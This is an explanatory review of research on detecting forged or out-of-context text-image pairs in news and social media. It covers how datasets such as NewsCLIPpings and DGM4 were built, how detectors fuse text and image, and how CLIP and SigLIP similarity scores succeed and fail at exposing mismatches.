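# Detecting Forged Text-Image Pairs: How Detectors Combine the Two, and Why They Share No Standard Benchmark

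## What is a forged text-image pair, and what must a detector decide?

A forged text-image pair, or paired forgery, is a text and an image presented together where the text, the image, both, or the link between them is false or synthetic. Most cases are news photos with captions or social-media posts with a picture attached. A detector has to handle two modalities (kinds of input, here text and image), and much of the research concerns how to combine them. A detector also needs a definition of a fake, and definitions differ between papers more than their shared vocabulary suggests.

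Suppose a newspaper prints a photo of a town's mayor standing knee-deep in a flooded street beside a rescue boat. The caption reads "The mayor visits Mill Street on Tuesday after the river burst its banks." The photographer took the picture there that day and nobody has edited it, so the photo and caption are both genuine and they match.

The easiest way to turn this into a forgery is to leave the photo alone and give it a caption from another story, such as "The mayor inspects the damage after the Northfield dam collapse." The dam did collapse and the caption is genuine, but it belongs to a different photo. Researchers call this an out-of-context pair. A forger can also edit the photo, putting the face of the mayor's election rival on the mayor's body so that the rival gets credit for the visit, or use an image generator to create the whole scene from the caption. The text may be synthetic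 as well. A language model can write an accurate caption for the real photo, or one that adds a booing crowd. When both halves are synthetic, they may still agree. For example, a forger can generate a picture of the mayor leaving in the boat while families wait on rooftops, then have a language model write a matching caption. This is an aligned forgery, a forged pair whose text was written to agree with its synthetic or edited image.

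Most of these have real counterparts. After US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, social media users shared a photo of an American soldier with a hooded prisoner, claiming the prisoner was Maduro. Chopra (2026) reported in *AI and outdated visuals fuel misinformation after Maduro capture* that the photo was from 2003 and showed the capture of Saddam Hussein. In October 2026, a TikTok post showed Donald Trump walking with John F. Kennedy Jr., who died in 1999. According to Lead Stories' *FAKE Photo Showing Donald Trump Walking With JFK Jr. Is AI-Generated* (2026), the original photo, published in June 2025, showed only Trump. The same month, an entirely AI-generated picture of an elderly French couple in their underwear circulated with the claim that attackers had stripped and robbed them during riots. Full Fact's *Photo of elderly French couple ‘stripped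 and robbed’ during riots is AI* (2026) found no official report of such an attack.

### Three questions behind the word "fake"

Papers use "fake" to mean at least three things: that a machine made the item, that someone altered it, or that it misleads. The flood photo and its variants get different labels depending on which meaning a paper uses.

| Variant | Machine-made? | Altered? | Misleading? |
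|---|---|---|---|
| Original photo and caption | No | No | No |
| Original photo, dam-collapse caption | No | No | Yes |
| Rival's face on the mayor's body, caption naming the rival | In part, if software synthesized the face | Yes | Yes |
| Photo generated from the true caption | Image only | No, there was no original | Disputed |
| Original photo, accurate caption by a language model | Text only | No | No |
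| Generated photo of the mayor fleeing, caption to match | Both | No, there was no original | Yes |

Image forensics, the study of how pictures were produced, treats the first two questions separately. *An Overview of Recent Work in Media Forensics* (Bhagtani, Yadav and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes unaltered images, manipulated images (someone changed a portion) and synthesized images (a program generated the whole). It notes that the changed portion of a manipulated image may itself be synthetic. The Trump picture is an example, and Lead Stories labels it "AI-Generated" even though it began as a real photo. The label is defensible, but a dataset builder who copied it would group an edited photo with wholly synthetic images.

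The table marks the photo generated from a true caption as disputed because careful people label such pictures in opposite ways. The White House had already confirmed Maduro's capture when pictures of him under guard at an airfield began to spread, but EBU's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* still treats them as forgeries because no camera took them. By contrast, the test collection in *EviScene* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes generated images of documented situations under the label "supported", because the label depends on whether the depicted situation is factual, however the image was made. Both positions are reasonable, and they become a problem only when someone trains a detector on one and tests it on the other.

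Some recent work avoids the choice by giving every pair two labels. Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multimodal Fake News Detection in the Generative AI Era*, record separately whether a news item is true and whether it contains generated content. Of their 15,154 items, 9,473 are true but only 5,583 have no generated content, so at least 3,890 true items contain generated text or a generated image. A detector that labeled every item with generated content fake would misclassify at least 41% of the true items. This percentage reflects how Shen and colleagues built the dataset and is not an estimate of the proportion online.

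The best available figures on how common each type of forgery is come from *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026), which gathered about 66,000 image posts from X, along with the Community Notes (crowdsourced fact-checks) that users had written on them. In 60.2% of cases the image was authentic and the context misleading; 23.3% involved an edited image and 16.3% an AI-generated one. The paper sorted the posts using keywords and an AI model, and the labels were correct 91% to 95% of the time in a hand-checked sample of images. The data cover only what users chose to flag between 2021 and January 2026, while the volume of AI-generated content was rising. With those reservations, a detector that looks only for synthetic or edited pixels would have nothing to find in most of these posts.

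*Fact or Fake?* (Sagar, Bennamoun and colleagues, 2026) tested image-only deepfake detectors on two collections of image-text misinformation. The detectors' F1, a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed fakes against false alarms, was 0.26 to 0.53 on one collection and 0.33 to 0.49 on the other. Adding their verdicts to a fact-checking system that searched for evidence lowered that system's score by 0.04 to 0.08. Sagar and colleagues blame the assumption that the authenticity of an image determines whether the claim beside it is true. The low scores do not show that the detectors are bad at spotting altered pixels, because the test measured a different task.

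### The parts of a detector and how to score it

Nearly every detector in this field begins with an encoder, a neural network that turns a text or an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. An image encoder might turn the flood photo into several hundred numbers, and a good one gives similar pictures similar embeddings. Some developers train a text encoder and an image encoder together so that matching captions and photos get similar embeddings. OpenAI's CLIP is the best-known example. A classifier then turns the embedding into a score or a label such as "forged".

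Training an encoder takes a lot of computation, so many researchers use a ready-made one and keep its weights fixed, or "frozen", while they train a classifier on its output. Sharma and Patil (2026), in *What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?*, froze every encoder and trained only small classifiers, which let them run 3,375 experiments on a modest graphics card with 16 GB of memory.

To see what the usual scores measure, suppose a detector checks 1,000 posts, 100 of which are forgeries. It flags 120 posts, and 80 of those are forgeries. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. Here the detector correctly flags 80 posts and leaves 860 genuine ones alone, so its accuracy is 94%, but a detector that never flagged anything would score 90%. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are forgeries, here 80 out of 120, or 67%, so one accusation in three is false. Sharma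 and Patil rank detectors mainly by macro-precision, the average of the precision on "forged" verdicts and the precision on "genuine" verdicts (82% in this example), because they consider false accusations harmful.

Plain accuracy has this weakness in practice too. Wang and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, without search tools, on 1,527 images, of which 1,150 depicted something false. The model correctly classified 97% of the false images but only 29% of the rest. Its overall accuracy was about 80%, compared with the 75% it would have scored by answering "false" every time.

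Accuracy and precision depend on the threshold, the score above which the detector flags a post. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a detector scores a random fake above a random genuine item, so random guessing gives 50%. In the spam filter example from Google's machine-learning course, a filter with a perfect AUROC ranks every spam email above every legitimate one. A detector with a high AUROC can still make poor decisions if its operator sets the threshold badly.

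All of these numbers tend to overstate how well a detector works when the training and test pairs come from the same dataset. Suppose every genuine photo in a collection came from one news agency and had the same width in pixels. A classifier could score well by learning the width. Such a clue, which predicts the label in one dataset but has nothing to do with forgery in general, is called a shortcut. The standard way to expose shortcuts is a cross-dataset test, which trains the detector on one dataset and tests it on another.

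### Early, late and fusion-free

Early fusion joins text and image before any decision, either at the input or as embeddings. In its simplest form, the detector places the image embedding *v* and the text embedding *t* end to end and passes them to one classifier *h*, so the verdict is *h*([*v*; *t*]). Late fusion scores text and image separately and combines the scores with a trained rule or an average. If the image detector gives the flood photo 0.9 and the text detector gives the caption 0.3, the average for the pair is 0.6. Fusion-free detection has no component trained to merge the two modalities for this task. For example, it can show the photo and caption to a multimodal language model, a large language model that accepts images as well as text and answers in text, and ask whether they belong together.

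The literature does not use these names consistently. The survey *Multimodal Machine Learning* (2017) defines them in nearly the same way, with early fusion combining features as soon as the system extracts them and late fusion happening after each modality has produced a decision. In *Multimodal Classification*, Sleeman, Kapoor and Ghosh (2021) complain that authors use "early", "late" and "intermediate" with definitions that "are not always the same". Their own scheme extends "late" to cover learned features from separate networks as well as final class probabilities. *Multimodal Methods for Analyzing Learning and Training Environments* (2024) reserves "early" for raw data and treats "mid fusion" as a separate category. Of the 73 papers it reviews, it counts 3 as early fusion and 27 as mid fusion, a ratio that would be very different if joined embeddings counted as early.

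Detection papers also name fusion strategies inconsistently. *Exploring the Collaborative Advantage of Low-level Information on Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses "late fusion" for joining the feature vectors of several kinds of evidence from one image and training a single classifier on the result. Sharma and Patil do the same with an image embedding and a text embedding, but call it early fusion. They use "mid" for joining the scores of two separate classifiers and "late" for joining their probabilities, though both are late fusion as defined above. Two papers can therefore report that opposite strategies worked best when they built much the same system. The only reliable way to classify a system is by what it joins, which is inputs or embeddings in early fusion and scores in late fusion.

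### From two fields to one

Image forensics and fake-news detection developed separately. Forensic methods look for physical traces in the image and don't use the caption. A camera's lens, colour processing and compression leave a pattern in the file, as Bhagtani and colleagues explain, and pasting in part of another picture disturbs it. Image generators leave their own patterns. Research on fake news started with the wording of a story or the way it spread, and Shen and colleagues describe its early form as a problem of classifying content.

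Detectors began to combine text and images because so many rumours on social media came with a picture. Shen and colleagues credit a 2017 model by Jin and co-workers, built for rumours on the Chinese platform Weibo, as one of the first to do this. Its dataset held 9,528 posts from 2012 to 2016, split almost evenly between true and false. Several models followed within three years, including EANN, which was designed to stop the classifier from memorizing particular news events, and SpotFake, which used ready-made encoders. According to *Decoupling and Regulating Modality Heads for Fake News Detection under Missing Modality* (2026), the first methods simply joined text and image features together. Later methods used cross-attention, a network layer in which each part of one modality draws on the relevant parts of the other. Alongside these, other models were developed to check whether the text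 and image agree.

People had posted the fakes in those early collections, but other researchers made their own. NewsCLIPpings, released in 2021, contains genuine news captions that software matched with the wrong genuine photos. By 2023 some collections included synthetic content, such as DGM4, which has news pairs with edited faces and words, and COCOFake, which has images generated from captions. Such collections were still rare. *Detecting Multimedia Generated by Large AI Models* (Lin, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) lists 20 public datasets for text, 22 for images and only these two for several modalities at once.

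Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Unified Multimodal Misinformation Detection in Social Media* that most detectors still specialized in either misinformation written by people or content generated by AI. But a platform usually cannot know in advance which of the two a new post is.

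## Which datasets of forged pairs exist, and how were they made?

A detector can learn only the clues in its training data, and those clues depend on how the fakes were made. Dataset builders have paired genuine photos with the wrong captions, edited faces and words, generated whole news items, and used a language model to judge articles that nobody had forged. Six datasets cover these methods: NewsCLIPpings, DGM4, MiRAGeNews, MMFakeBench, VLDBench and RU-AI. NewsCLIPpings, DGM4 and part of MMFakeBench draw on VisualNews, a collection of genuine captioned photos from the Guardian, the BBC, USA Today and the Washington Post.

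### Moving genuine photos to other captions

To make *NewsCLIPpings*, Luo, Darrell and Rohrbach (2021) mismatched genuine captions and photos. Their program kept a caption and replaced its photo with another from VisualNews. In the flood example, it would keep the sentence about the mayor's visit to Mill Street and look for a different picture.

Random replacement photos would be too easy to detect. When the team gave CLIP a news caption with the right photo and four random ones, CLIP picked the right photo 97% of the time. The program therefore searched for convincing replacements in four ways. The first search took the photo that CLIP rated closest to the original caption, and the second took the photo whose own caption was closest to the original caption. The third looked for the same person in a different setting, and the fourth looked for a similar place, such as another flooded street.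 The original and the replacement had to be at least 30 days apart. Except in the same-person search, their captions could not share any names of people, places or organizations.

Genuine photos still tended to fit their captions better than the replacements did, so a detector could have done well using only CLIP's score for the match. To prevent this, the program chose replacements that scored at least as high as the genuine photo where possible. It then discarded the fakes that scored furthest below the genuine photo, until only half of the remaining fakes scored lower than the genuine photo. As a result, CLIP without further training picks the genuine photo over its replacement exactly half the time.

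The text alone gives no hint either, because every caption appears twice, once with its own photo and once with a replacement. Earlier datasets had made fakes by changing names in the text, and Luo and colleagues showed that such fakes can often be detected without the images. Their model, trained only on the names in one such dataset, TamperedNews, scored 90% on one task, against 93% for the original system, which used text and images. On another task, it scored 96%, against 76% for the original system. In the mixed subset of NewsCLIPpings, by contrast, a classifier given only the images scored 53%.

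People find these fakes hard to spot. Five crowd workers judged each of 200 pairs, half of them fake, without using a search engine. They recognized 96% of the genuine pairs and 35% of the fakes. All five workers missed 31 of the 100 fakes, and the team estimated that people who knew more about the people and events could identify about two-thirds of those 31. That leaves about ten fakes that may be impossible to identify from the pair alone.

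The full dataset has 988,283 distinct pairs. Later work on out-of-context pairs often uses a subset of 85,360, with equal numbers from the four searches. *Multi-MLLM Knowledge Distillation for Out-of-Context News Detection* (2025) uses this subset and cites three earlier papers that did the same.

### Editing faces and words

*Detecting and Grounding Multi-Modal Media Manipulation* (Shao, Wu and Liu, 2023) introduced DGM4. Grounding means pointing to the forged image region or the forged words, so each edited face has bounding box coordinates and each edited caption has a list of the changed words. A longer paper, *Detecting and Grounding Multi-Modal Media Manipulation and Beyond* (Shao, Wu and colleagues, 2023), describes the full procedure. The team started with VisualNews and kept pairs whose photo had a few clearly visible faces and whose caption had 5 to 30 words, including a verb. They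 also dropped pairs with a very low CLIP score, because some VisualNews captions had little to do with their photos.

One of the two face edits changes who is in the picture. The team used two face-swapping programs, SimSwap and InfoSwap, to replace the largest face in the photo with a random face from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. They then counted the faces again and rejected the result if the number had changed, since a face-detection program often fails to recognize a badly made face.

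The other face edit keeps the person and reverses the expression:

1. A classifier sorts the face as positive (happy) or negative (angry, disgusted, afraid, sad or surprised). If the face is neutral, its second-strongest emotion decides.
2. One of two editing programs, HFGI or StyleCLIP, pushes the face towards the opposite emotion. StyleCLIP takes a written instruction such as "an angry face".
3. The software cuts out the edited face along its outline and blends it back into the photo.

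For a text swap, a program takes the first person named in the caption and searches for another caption that names the same person but has a different meaning. A photo of the mayor in the flood might get a caption about the same mayor opening a library. The program rejects the new caption if the photo it came with looks too much like the original photo, because both captions may then describe the same event. The swapped text is a genuine caption of another photo, so the result is an out-of-context pair like those in NewsCLIPpings, except that the program replaces the caption rather than the photo.

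The second text edit reverses the caption's sentiment. The team used a language model to sort the captions by sentiment and discarded the neutral ones, which left 21,194 positive and 19,602 negative. One model then deleted the sentiment words from each caption, and another, trained on the sorted captions, replaced them with words of the opposite sentiment, so "greeted" might become "detained". The rest of the caption stayed the same. The team kept the new caption only if a sentiment check confirmed the reversal.

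DGM4 has 230,000 photo-caption pairs, of which 77,426 are original and 152,574 are manipulated. Each photo can be original, face-swapped or emotion-edited, and each caption can be original, swapped or sentiment-edited, which gives nine combinations, eight of them fake. The manipulated pairs contain 66,722 face swaps, 56,411 emotion edits, 43,546 swapped captions and 18,588 sentiment edits. Both the image and the text are edited in 32,693 pairs.

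By subtraction, 90,440 of the fakes (59%) pair an edited face with an untouched caption. Only 12% contain any machine-written words. Training on DGM4 therefore exposes a detector to far more face editing than synthetic text. In many pairs, the image and caption also conflict, because the team edited images and text separately and did not rewrite captions to fit the new faces. The later datasets MDSM and SAMM make the image and caption agree.

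To discourage detectors from relying on shortcuts, the team added compression, blur and similar damage to half of the pairs, since such damage can hide traces of editing in real posts. They also split the data roughly 7:1:2 into training, validation and test sets so that versions of the same original pair could not appear in both training and test.

### Generating new items

In *MiRAGeNews*, Huang, Dugan and colleagues (2024) used AI to generate both the caption and the image in every fake pair. They started with 6,500 captioned photos from the New York Times. They gave each caption to GPT-4 and told it to "generate fictional captions that could be considered harmful or misleading" while keeping all the names. The image generator Midjourney V5.2 then made an image from the new caption, with the same proportions as the original photo. The caption and image tend to agree because the caption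 was the prompt for the image.

The image and caption in each pair are either both real or both generated, so a detector can classify the pair from either one alone. On test pairs from the same sources as the training data, the team's image-only detector was 98.0% accurate and their text-only detector was 83.2% accurate. Using both gave 98.4%, only 0.4 percentage points more than the image alone.

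The dataset has 12,500 pairs for training and validation and 2,500 for testing. The test pairs form five sets of 500. One set uses the New York Times and Midjourney, as the training data does. The other four combine real news from the BBC or CNN with images from DALL-E 3 or Stable Diffusion XL, none of which appear in the training data. GPT-4 wrote the fake captions in all five sets, so the test measures how well a detector handles new image generators but not a new text generator. Sharma and Patil found that 841 of the 15,000 records had no image and used the remaining 14,159.

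*RU-AI* also consists of real and machine-made items, but the machine-made ones were not meant to mislead anyone. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) took captioned photos from three public collections (COCO, Flickr8K and Places205) and recordings of people speaking the captions, then made a machine copy of each item. Language models rephrased the captions, image generators made new pictures from the caption and the original photo, and speech synthesizers read the captions aloud. A RU-AI copy of the flood pair would be a new picture of a man in a flooded street, with a reworded caption that was still true. Items are labeled only as real or machine-made.

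Five models made the copies in each modality. The text models were ChatGPT, Llama 2, RWKV, Mixtral and PaLM 2. Each of the three modalities has 245,895 originals and the same number of machine-made copies, for a total of 1,475,370 items. The paper's introduction instead gives 1,229,475 machine-made items, which would mean five copies of each original. But the model-by-model counts add up to one copy of each original per modality, so half of the items are machine-made.

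The team removed two possible shortcuts for detectors. Many human captions in Places205 had no punctuation, so the team added it with software; otherwise, a detector could have used a missing full stop to identify a caption as human. The team also kept the generated images in the same proportions as the originals. A second version of the dataset adds noise, such as misspelled words, speckled images, or café sounds behind the voice, to 60% of the items.

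### Mixing sources and labeling real news

Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) built *MMFakeBench* to test detectors without specifying the kind of fake in advance. It contains 11,000 pairs in four classes: 3,300 with false text, 1,100 with a false image, 3,300 in which text and image do not match, and 3,300 real pairs.

Some of the false texts are rumours that fact-checkers at PolitiFact and GossipCop collected, some are Wikipedia sentences that people altered for the earlier FEVER dataset, and ChatGPT wrote the rest. Each text has an image that seems to support it, either a real news photo that CLIP rated as a close match or a picture generated by Stable Diffusion XL, DALL-E 3 or Midjourney V6.

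In the false-image class, the text is true. Half of the images are Photoshopped pictures from the Reddit collection Fakeddit. Volunteers picked these 550 from 7,693 candidates, leaving out merely decorative edits. Midjourney generated the other half from true captions with something false added. For instance, ChatGPT changed a caption about boats on the Thames so that the Queen's face appeared in the river.

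The mismatched pairs in MMFakeBench are largely reused from earlier datasets. Some come directly from NewsCLIPpings, and some are sentiment edits from DGM4. The rest recombine original and edited pairs from COCO-Counterfactuals, a set of captioned photos with small machine-made changes. Anyone who trains a detector on NewsCLIPpings or DGM4 and tests it on MMFakeBench should therefore check that no items appear in both.

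The real pairs come in equal numbers from COCO, Fakeddit and the four VisualNews outlets. Liu and colleagues chose these sources because many of the fakes also come from them. But none of the real texts come from PolitiFact, GossipCop or FEVER, which supply some of the fake ones, so a detector could learn to tell a photo caption from a headline or an encyclopedia sentence instead of learning to detect forgery. The real texts also average 15.8 words, compared with 12.6 for the fakes. MMFakeBench has 1,000 validation pairs and 10,000 test pairs but no training set, so Sharma and Patil made one by splitting the collection 80/20.

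Raza, Vayani and colleagues (2025) built *VLDBench* from 31,339 articles from 58 news outlets, keeping the first image from each article. They made no fakes themselves. They asked GPT-4o three times whether each article was likely or unlikely to contain disinformation, and used the majority answer. A team of 22 reviewers then checked the labels. The final label is "likely" for 57.1% of the articles.

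That share is very high for a list of outlets that includes Reuters, AP and Canada's CBC, and it suggests that the label covers much more than forgery. The paper defines disinformation as false or misleading material created or spread to deceive, and intent is hard to establish from an article and a photo. All five articles in the paper's data sample are labeled "likely", including a Guardian piece on how to watch a CNN interview with Kamala Harris and Tim Walz.

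Raza and colleagues report good agreement on the labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. However, an appendix gives typical values of only 0.2 to 0.4. Better evidence comes from 1,000 articles that experts labeled without seeing GPT-4o's answers. GPT-4o's F1 on these was 0.89, so its labels mostly matched the experts'. Even so, a detector trained on VLDBench learns to reproduce GPT-4o's corrected labels for news articles, which is a different skill from finding a forged photo or caption.

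### The six datasets compared

In the table, "fake" stands for whichever label a dataset uses for the items a detector should flag.

| | NewsCLIPpings | DGM4 | MiRAGeNews | MMFakeBench | VLDBench | RU-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 988,283 pairs; 85,360 in the common subset | 230,000 pairs | 15,000 pairs | 11,000 pairs | 31,339 article-image pairs | 245,895 originals and as many copies per modality |
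| Source | VisualNews | VisualNews | New York Times, BBC, CNN | Earlier datasets, plus new items | 58 news outlets | COCO, Flickr8K, Places205 |
| What is forged | The pairing | Face, caption or both | Image and caption | Text, image or their link | Nothing by the builders | Nothing; machines copied each item |
| Who or what wrote the text | News staff | News staff; a model replaced sentiment words in 18,588 pairs | News staff (real), GPT-4 (fake) | News staff, other people, ChatGPT | News staff | People (real), five language models (copies) |
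| Meaning of "fake" | Photo belongs to another caption | Face or caption edited or swapped | Both halves generated | False text, false image or mismatch | Likely disinformation | Machine-made |
| Share of fakes | 50% | 66% | 50% | 70% | 57% | 50% |
| Training split | 71,072 pairs in the common subset | About 70% | 12,500 pairs, including validation | None | 70% | 80% |
| Generators | None | SimSwap, InfoSwap, HFGI, StyleCLIP; a sentiment-rewriting model | GPT-4, Midjourney V5.2; DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion XL in the test only | ChatGPT, Stable Diffusion XL, DALL-E 3, Midjourney V6; editing models from earlier datasets | None; GPT-4o helped with labels | Five each for text, image and voice |

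All of these generators date from 2024 or earlier, so a high score on any of the six datasets does not show that a detector can recognize output from current generators.

In DGM4, 152,574 of the 230,000 pairs are fake, or 66.3%. If the test split has the same share, a program that labels every pair fake would be about 66% accurate. Its F1 for fakes would be higher, about 0.80, because it catches every fake and about two-thirds of the pairs it labels fake really are. Its AUROC would be 50%, since it gives every pair the same score. An accuracy of 75% would therefore be 9 points above this baseline on DGM4 but 25 points above it on NewsCLIPpings.

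Liu and colleagues tested a small multimodal language model called VILA on MMFakeBench. It put every pair in the same fake category, which made it 70% accurate at telling fake from real because 70% of the pairs were fake. Human participants were 56.8% accurate.

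## Can a similarity score from CLIP expose a mismatched pair?

Luo and colleagues used CLIP to find convincing wrong photos for NewsCLIPpings. A detector can use the same model to score how well a caption and its photo match, and flag the pair if the score is low. This catches many out-of-context pairs, because a photo from another story usually fits the caption less well than the original. It works badly when the falsehood is a detail such as a name or a date.

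### How CLIP learns to match photos and captions

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images and the texts that accompanied them on the internet. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, explain that they first trained a model to predict the exact words of each caption. It learned slowly, since many different texts can accompany the same picture. They switched to contrastive pretraining, an easier task in which the model only has to work out which text belongs to which image. Each training step goes as follows:

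1. The software takes a batch of *N* matching image-text pairs. CLIP's batches had 32,768.
2. An image encoder turns each image *i* into an embedding *v*ᵢ, and a text encoder turns each text *j* into an embedding *t*ⱼ of the same length.
3. The software computes the cosine similarity *s*ᵢⱼ of every image with every text, which is the dot product of *v*ᵢ and *t*ⱼ divided by the product of their lengths. This gives an *N*-by-*N* table, with the *N* matching pairs on the diagonal and mismatches everywhere else.
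4. A loss function measures how far the table is from the ideal, and the software adjusts both encoders to reduce the loss. This tends to raise the similarities on the diagonal and lower the rest.

The loss *L* is

*L* = −1/(2*N*) · Σᵢ (log *p*ᵢ + log *q*ᵢ)

where

*p*ᵢ = exp(*k* *s*ᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*k* *s*ᵢⱼ) and *q*ᵢ = exp(*k* *s*ᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*k* *s*ⱼᵢ).

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gives to the right text for image *i*, out of all *N* texts in the batch, and *q*ᵢ is the probability it gives to the right image for text *i*. The sums run over the whole batch, and log is the natural logarithm. The model learns the positive scaling factor *k* during training. A larger *k* makes the probabilities more sensitive to small differences in similarity.

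Suppose a batch has two pairs: the photo of the mayor in the flood and a photo of a library opening, each with its caption. The similarities below are invented, and *k* is 10.

| | Flood caption | Library caption |
|---|---|---|
| Flood photo | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Library photo | 0.10 | 0.30 |

For the flood photo, the scaled similarities are 3 and 2, so the right caption gets a probability of e³/(e³ + e²), or 0.73. For the library photo, they are 1 and 3, and the right caption gets 0.88. Down the columns, the right photo gets 0.88 for the flood caption and 0.73 for the library caption. The loss is minus the average of the logarithms of these four probabilities, which is 0.22. If training raised both matching similarities to 0.40 and lowered the other two to 0.10 and 0, the loss would fall to 0.03.

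Adding 0.10 to all four similarities would leave the loss at 0.22, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between similarities in the batch. CLIP's training therefore doesn't set a minimum score for a match, and anyone who wants a threshold has to find it with other data.

### SigLIP's pairwise version

SigLIP, a later model from Google DeepMind, asks a separate yes-or-no question about every cell of the table: do this image and this text belong together? Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, use the loss

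*L* = −(1/*N*) · Σᵢ Σⱼ log σ(*z*ᵢⱼ (*k* *s*ᵢⱼ + *b*))

The label *z*ᵢⱼ is 1 if image *i* and text *j* are a matching pair and −1 if they are not. The sigmoid function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*x*)) turns any number into a probability. The learned bias *b* shifts all the scores up or down. *N*, *k* and *s*ᵢⱼ mean the same as before. (The formula printed in the paper has the sign of *b* reversed, so the version here follows the paper's pseudocode.) Training starts with *k* at 10 and *b* at −10 so that the model initially gives pairs a low probability of matching, because nearly all the cells are mismatches.

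For the same invented table, with *k* at 10 and *b* at −2.5, the model gives each of the two correct pairs a 62% chance of being a match, the flood photo with the library caption 38%, and the library photo with the flood caption 18%. The loss is 0.81. Adding 0.10 to every similarity would now change the loss, so a SigLIP score can be interpreted for a single pair, without a batch to compare it with.

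SigLIP's loss looks better suited to a detector than CLIP's, although Zhai and colleagues mainly wanted more efficient training. It needs less memory than CLIP's and did better with batches under about 16,000 pairs, but the gap closed with larger batches. The mismatches SigLIP learns from are also mostly easy ones, like a flood photo with a library caption, while a forger would look for a closer match.

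### From a score to a verdict

*Similarity over Factuality* (Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues, 2024) provides the most useful test of similarity scores. It used ViT-L/14, one of the larger versions of CLIP, to compare captions with photos in the common subset of NewsCLIPpings. The median similarity was 0.27 for genuine pairs and 0.19 for out-of-context ones. Even a good match scores far below 1, partly because CLIP places images and texts in separate regions of the embedding space, which is known as the "modality gap". *BiCLIP* (2026) notes that SigLIP has the same gap.

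A small classifier given only the CLIP similarity score was 80.7% accurate on a dataset where guessing gives 50%. With one number as input, such a classifier does little more than apply a threshold, yet it beat two more complicated systems that also used only the text-image pair (71% and 77.1%) and came close to a third (81.7%).

That result is surprising because Luo and colleagues had filtered NewsCLIPpings so that CLIP's score would favor the genuine photo only half the time, and when they fine-tuned CLIP on the mixed subset, it reached just 60%. The likely explanation is that they used a smaller version of CLIP, ViT-B/32, for both the filtering and the fine-tuning. Filtering with one encoder leaves differences that only a stronger encoder can measure, so a dataset that was hard for ViT-B/32 became much easier with later models.

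A threshold that works on one dataset may fail on another. Papadopoulos and colleagues also tested on VERITE, a benchmark of 1,000 annotated pairs, where the median scores were 0.31 for true pairs and 0.24 for out-of-context ones. A threshold of 0.23, halfway between the two NewsCLIPpings medians, would miss more than half of VERITE's out-of-context pairs. The one-number classifier, trained on NewsCLIPpings, separated VERITE's true pairs from its out-of-context ones with 70.9% accuracy.

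The team then added evidence from the web. An earlier project had searched for images using each caption and for texts using each photo. Papadopoulos and colleagues added the closest image and the closest text to each pair, then measured the six similarities among the four items. A small classifier using these six numbers reached 90.0% on NewsCLIPpings, compared with 88.4% for SNIFFER, which is built on a large language model, and 90.3% for the best earlier system. A random forest, another simple classifier, still did well with only 710 training examples, 1% of the usual number.

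The paper argues that if six similarities are enough to match the best systems, a high score on NewsCLIPpings does not show that a detector can check facts. The genuine pairs come from four major news outlets, so a web search often finds the same article or a closely related one. The median similarity between a pair's photo and the closest photo found was 0.91 for genuine pairs and 0.69 for out-of-context ones. A classifier can therefore learn to label a pair genuine when the search finds something nearly identical.

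Calling this a "shortcut" is slightly harsh, since fact-checkers also use reverse image search to look for a photo's original caption, and finding it is good evidence. But search results will rarely be as good for a photo from a private phone as for one from the BBC.

The stronger evidence for their conclusion comes from the 338 "miscaptioned" pairs in VERITE. In these, the photo is real and the caption is closely related to it but gets something important wrong, such as the person, the date or the event. The six-number classifier correctly labeled 12.4% of them and 89.9% of the true pairs, so its accuracy at telling the two apart was 51%, about the same as guessing. The median caption-photo similarity was 0.29 for miscaptioned pairs, almost the same as the 0.31 for true ones. Papadopoulos and colleagues recommend that researchers stop relying only on automatically mismatched datasets, add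 miscaptioned photos to the training data, and test whether a detector responds to factual errors.

Even on out-of-context pairs, the error rates would be a problem in practice. The same classifier caught 70.8% of those in VERITE and wrongly flagged about 10% of the true pairs. If 100 of 1,000 posts were out of context, it would catch about 71 of them but also flag about 91 genuine posts, so more than half of the flagged posts would be genuine.

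### Agreement is not truth

Similarity measures agreement between text and image. It does not measure whether the text is true or where the image came from. The 2003 photo of a soldier with a hooded prisoner agrees quite well with the claim that the prisoner is Nicolás Maduro, since nothing visible contradicts it. A picture that someone generated from a false caption may match that caption better than most news photos match theirs. (CLIP's image embeddings can help to identify synthetic pictures, but that is a different use of the model and needs a trained classifier.)

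The score also has trouble with agreement itself, and several experiments show where.

CLIP can connect a face with a name if it saw enough captioned photos of that person in training. *Does CLIP Know My Face?* (2022) uses this as a privacy test. It compares photos of a person's face with phrases like "a photo of [name]" for many candidate names, and checks whether the right name matches best. CLIP might well identify a head of government this way, but probably not the mayor of a small town. When *Towards Identity-Aware Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2024) searched a photo collection by people's names, the original CLIP did poorly. Fine-tuning the image encoder to recognize identities raised by 55% the share of searches that returned the right photo first.

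Recognizing the person does not help if the photo shows the right person at the wrong event. In the part of NewsCLIPpings that uses such photos, a fine-tuned CLIP was 61% accurate. VisualBERT, which had learned from captions with all the names removed, was 59% accurate, so CLIP's knowledge of names helped very little there. It helped more when the mismatched photo had a similar original caption but showed different people and places. On those pairs, CLIP was 69% accurate and VisualBERT was 57% accurate.

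A detector checking a person's name can do better with a dedicated face-recognition program. *Verifying Cross-modal Entity Consistency in News using Vision-language Models* (2025) found that comparing the face in a news photo with web photos of the named person worked better than asking multimodal language models. Places were harder to check because photos found for a city may show a different part of it, and an image search for "Liverpool" returned the football club.

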